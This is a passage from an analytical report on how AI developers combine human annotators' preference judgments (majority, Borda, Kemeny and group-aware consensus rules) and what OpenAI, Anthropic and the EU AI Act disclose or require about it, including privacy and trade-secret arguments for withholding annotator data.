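| 1 | Ten pairs of responses, each 9 to 1 | The same annotator every time |
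| 2 | Ten pairs of responses, each 9 to 1 | A different annotator each time |
| 3 | Five unanimous pairs about spreadsheets, three 6 to 4 pairs about religion | The same four annotators every time |

On panel 1, one person disagrees with every majority label. That person may be careless, or may be the only member of some group. On panel 2, the labels match every annotator's view nine times out of ten, so no one has much to complain about. Panel 3 disagrees only on one sensitive subject, where the same four people are always outvoted.

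Vote splits would identify panel 3, but panels 1 and 2 have identical splits. Only annotator-level data can tell those two apart.

### Published practice since 2022

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues published the number of annotators who worked on InstructGPT, their 73 percent agreement rate, instructions given to them, and the results of a demographic survey that 19 of them answered. They did not release the annotators' comparisons, so outsiders could criticize the process but not recalculate its results.

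Anthropic did roughly the opposite that year when it described how it trained a helpful and harmless assistant. It released its comparisons, each a chosen and a rejected conversation, but didn't identify the annotators, even by pseudonym. It reported that its researchers and annotators agreed about 63 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's 73 percent measured agreement among its annotators, so readers can't tell from the two figures which company's annotators disagreed more.

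Developers disclose little about how they aggregate preference judgments for current models. In the three-paragraph section on data and training in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that it filtered its datasets and used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, which helps the model follow OpenAI's guidelines and policies. The section gives no number of annotators, agreement rate or aggregation rule. It also doesn't show whether pairwise human judgments still played much part in training, or whether written policies had settled most disputes beforehand.

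OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form that European law requires, lists the size of the training text as more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI writes that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks", and gives the example of working with experienced professionals. The form doesn't include how many people judged responses, how often they agreed or what happened when they didn't.

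The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests of the finished model. Anthropic reports, for instance, that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. This result is useful to users, but they can't tell from it whose idea of even-handedness the training data contained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers crowd workers in less than a page. A section that short could give the number of workers and name a rule, but it couldn't include the vote splits or records needed for a recount.

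### How public-input exercises combined opinions

Developers have disclosed more about exercises in which they asked the public how models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably differ and ranked four responses to each prompt. OpenAI also had a model rank the responses using the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that model about 80 percent of the time.

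This is a third kind of agreement, between participants and a machine's interpretation of a document. The average would be the same whether a fifth of the participants always rejected the Spec's verdict or everyone rejected it a fifth of the time. OpenAI does report that the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

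OpenAI turned the rankings into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model drafted the changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'.

The automated method has its own aggregation rule. If closeness means the share of pairwise judgments that a ranking matches, the method favors the ranking that matches the most judgments. Social choice theorists call this the Kemeny rule. On the joke panel, ranking the full joke first, the gentler joke second and refusal last matches 22 of the 30 judgments. Swapping the two jokes matches only 20. The method would therefore favor a Spec that ranks the full joke first, against the wishes of the same four people as before.

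OpenAI's internal reviewers, rather than either method, decided which changes to adopt, which this report calls adjudication. The company defends this by arguing that people judging one prompt at a time don't see risks such as mass political manipulation. That is a reasonable argument for having a review, but the review also makes it impossible to tell from the published results how much influence participants had over any particular change. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them to future research. It acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

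*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, is much more explicit. It released the criteria that participants in the same study wrote and rated, such as "give a factual reply only". It also states how the researchers combined the data, using a different rule for each purpose.

They averaged each response's position across annotators to get a single crowd ranking. When everyone ranks the same responses, this is the Borda count. On the joke panel, the average positions are 1.6 for the gentler joke, 1.8 for the full joke and 2.6 for the refusal, so the gentler joke comes first. Two reasonable calculations on the same study's rankings could therefore have favored different responses, and readers can find this out only when a developer publishes the formula.

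To score a new response against the criteria, the researchers add up the contributions of the criteria that it meets and divide by the highest achievable score. Each contribution is

mean rating × n^(1/4)

where ratings run from −10 to 10 and n is the number of people who rated the criterion. A criterion that 16 people rate at 4 on average contributes 4 × 2 = 8. One that a single participant writes and rates at 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10. Simply adding up everyone's ratings would have given 64 and 10. The rule therefore gives a lone enthusiast a great deal of influence, which could protect a minority or reward exaggeration. It also can't distinguish division from indifference, because eight ratings of 10 and eight of −10 average zero.

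Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter version of the data, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one original criterion was that the response should include Islamic context, and another was that it should leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The short version includes neither. The researchers warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants, and they released the longer one so that others could try different methods.

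In a test on new responses, the scores predicted which of two responses an individual participant chose a little over 60 percent of the time, but predicted which of two ranked higher in the averaged crowd ranking about 75 percent of the time. A developer who published only the second figure would overstate how well the scores represent individuals. Hitzig and colleagues published both, and recommend reporting results for subgroups and under alternative weightings where preferences are split.

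Even this unusually full account leaves it unclear how the candidate responses were chosen. In 2025, OpenAI described them as three responses written to cover different opinions plus one from its model GPT-4o. Hitzig and colleagues describe four responses drawn at random from a set that simulated different viewpoints. The two descriptions may differ only in wording, but a response's standing under the Borda count can depend on which others are ranked with it.

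In Anthropic's best-known exercise in combining people's preferences, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers collected public preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a constitution and trained a language model to follow it. Sana and colleagues later tested their models against the constitution's 75 clauses.

On Polis, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people by how they vote rather than by demographics. Anthropic selected statements using a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. (The software also applies a small correction for groups with few votes, ignored here.)

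If the joke panel's two camps are the groups, a statement that the assistant may tell the full joke could have the support of all six people in the larger camp and none of the four in the smaller. Its score would be 1 × 0 = 0, despite 60 percent support overall. The rule can also rank a less popular statement above a more popular one. A statement supported by 95 percent of the larger camp and 45 percent of the smaller has 75 percent support overall and scores 0.43, while one supported by 70 percent of each camp scores 0.49.

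Group-aware consensus gives a small group as much influence as a large one, which protects minorities that the software recognizes as groups. It does this by leaving out contested statements. The constitution then contains no instruction on those issues, so the trained model's behavior there depends on its other principles and the habits it already had. An outsider who reads only the finished constitution might conclude that people agreed on most things, because the disagreements appear only in the rejected statements and their votes.

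### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring developers to document aggregation, although it mostly requires disclosure to authorities, not the public. Article 10 sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers must have suitable practices for preparing data, which includes annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation. The Act doesn't define aggregation here, and the word could equally mean merging databases or merging votes.

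Article 10 also covers the assumptions developers make about what their data measure and represent, which may matter more. A developer who stores only majority labels is assuming either that each item has a correct answer or that the majority should prevail, and could reasonably be required to document that assumption. The article also calls for developers to examine their data for biases and gaps, but it contains no instruction to keep vote splits or annotator-level data, and some of those biases would be impossible to find without them.

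An annex to the Act requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to describe labelling procedures. Regulators can read this documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

Most general-purpose models aren't high-risk systems in themselves and come under separate rules. Their developers must keep documentation for the EU's AI Office on how they obtained and selected training data, their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimize. An aggregation rule arguably belongs in that documentation, since it helps determine which responses the reward model favors, but the Act doesn't mention it by name.

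The public gets a summary on a standard form, like the one OpenAI completed for GPT-6 Astra. The form has fields for the amount and type of data, web crawlers, user data, synthetic data, copyright and illegal content, but none for annotators or their disagreements. OpenAI entered "N/A" in an optional field for other information about data processing. A developer can therefore complete the form without revealing that it used an aggregation rule.

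### Reasons to hold data back

The most serious objection to publishing annotator-level data is that it can expose the annotators. Someone who judges jokes about religion or answers about a government may face trouble at home if others learn how they voted. Removing names doesn't prevent this, because twenty judgments on pairs that split annotators evenly can form more than a million patterns. A colleague who remembers how somebody answered those twenty could probably find that person's row and read the rest of it.

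Demographic details make annotators easier to identify. Suppose seven attributes with two categories each divide people evenly into 128 profiles. In a pool of 100 annotators, about 46 would be the only person with their profile. In a pool of 1,000, hardly anyone would be, but real populations aren't evenly divided, so people with rare combinations would still be identifiable. These are often the people whose votes an outsider most wants to examine. European data-protection law also specially protects information about religion, ethnicity and political opinions.

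A developer can instead publish vote splits for each group. For the full joke against the gentler one, the splits are 6 to 2 in group M and 0 to 2 in group N, so an outsider could apply different weights. But N has only two members and they agree, so the split reveals how each of them voted. Withholding N's result doesn't help if the developer publishes the total of 6 to 4, because a reader can subtract M's votes from it. The developer could merge small groups or add random noise to the counts. Both protect annotators by making small groups harder to see, so the developer should at least report how many annotators each group had.

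Cost is a weaker objection where the data already exist. Keeping a pseudonymous identifier with each judgment costs almost nothing. If only one person judged each pair, however, there is no vote split to publish, and collecting several judgments on every pair would be expensive. A random sample would do for many purposes. With five annotators judging each of 500 pairs, or 2,500 judgments in total, a developer can estimate the share of pairs that divide such a panel with a standard error of about two percentage points. Outsiders couldn't recompute every label under a different rule, but they could see how much the choice of rule could matter.

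Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold some things, such as a full set of prompts, responses and judgments, because a competitor could train its own reward model on data the developer had paid for. A competitor would probably gain much less from learning that a developer used majority labels, had 300 annotators or dropped 8 percent of its items. OpenAI published comparable facts about InstructGPT in 2022, when it also had competitors.

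Audited access could address both privacy and secrecy. An independent auditor would examine the data on the developer's premises, recount the votes under several rules and publish only how much the results changed. For the joke panel, the auditor might report that weighting annotators to match the target population reverses two of the three majority labels, without revealing any votes or jokes. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that social choice theory could supply formal measures for audits. The share of labels that change would be a simple measure.

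If the developer chooses which aggregation rules an auditor may try, it can leave out those that would produce awkward results. Recounting labels also takes much less computation than retraining a model, so an audit may show that the labels would change without showing how much the assistant's behavior would change. Auditors also cannot recover annotators' identities or dropped items if the developer never stored them.

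The remaining worry is that annotators who know the rule can misreport their preferences to exploit it, as three members of the joke panel could under the Borda count. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the rule after it finishes collecting data. That works for a single round with paid annotators, but less well for continuous feedback from users, who can learn the rule from one release and exploit it before the next.

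Developers can also game disclosure. If customers or regulators reward high agreement rates, the easiest way to raise them is to drop contested items or dismiss the annotators who disagree. Reporting the number of dropped items and dismissed annotators next to the agreement rate makes this harder to hide.
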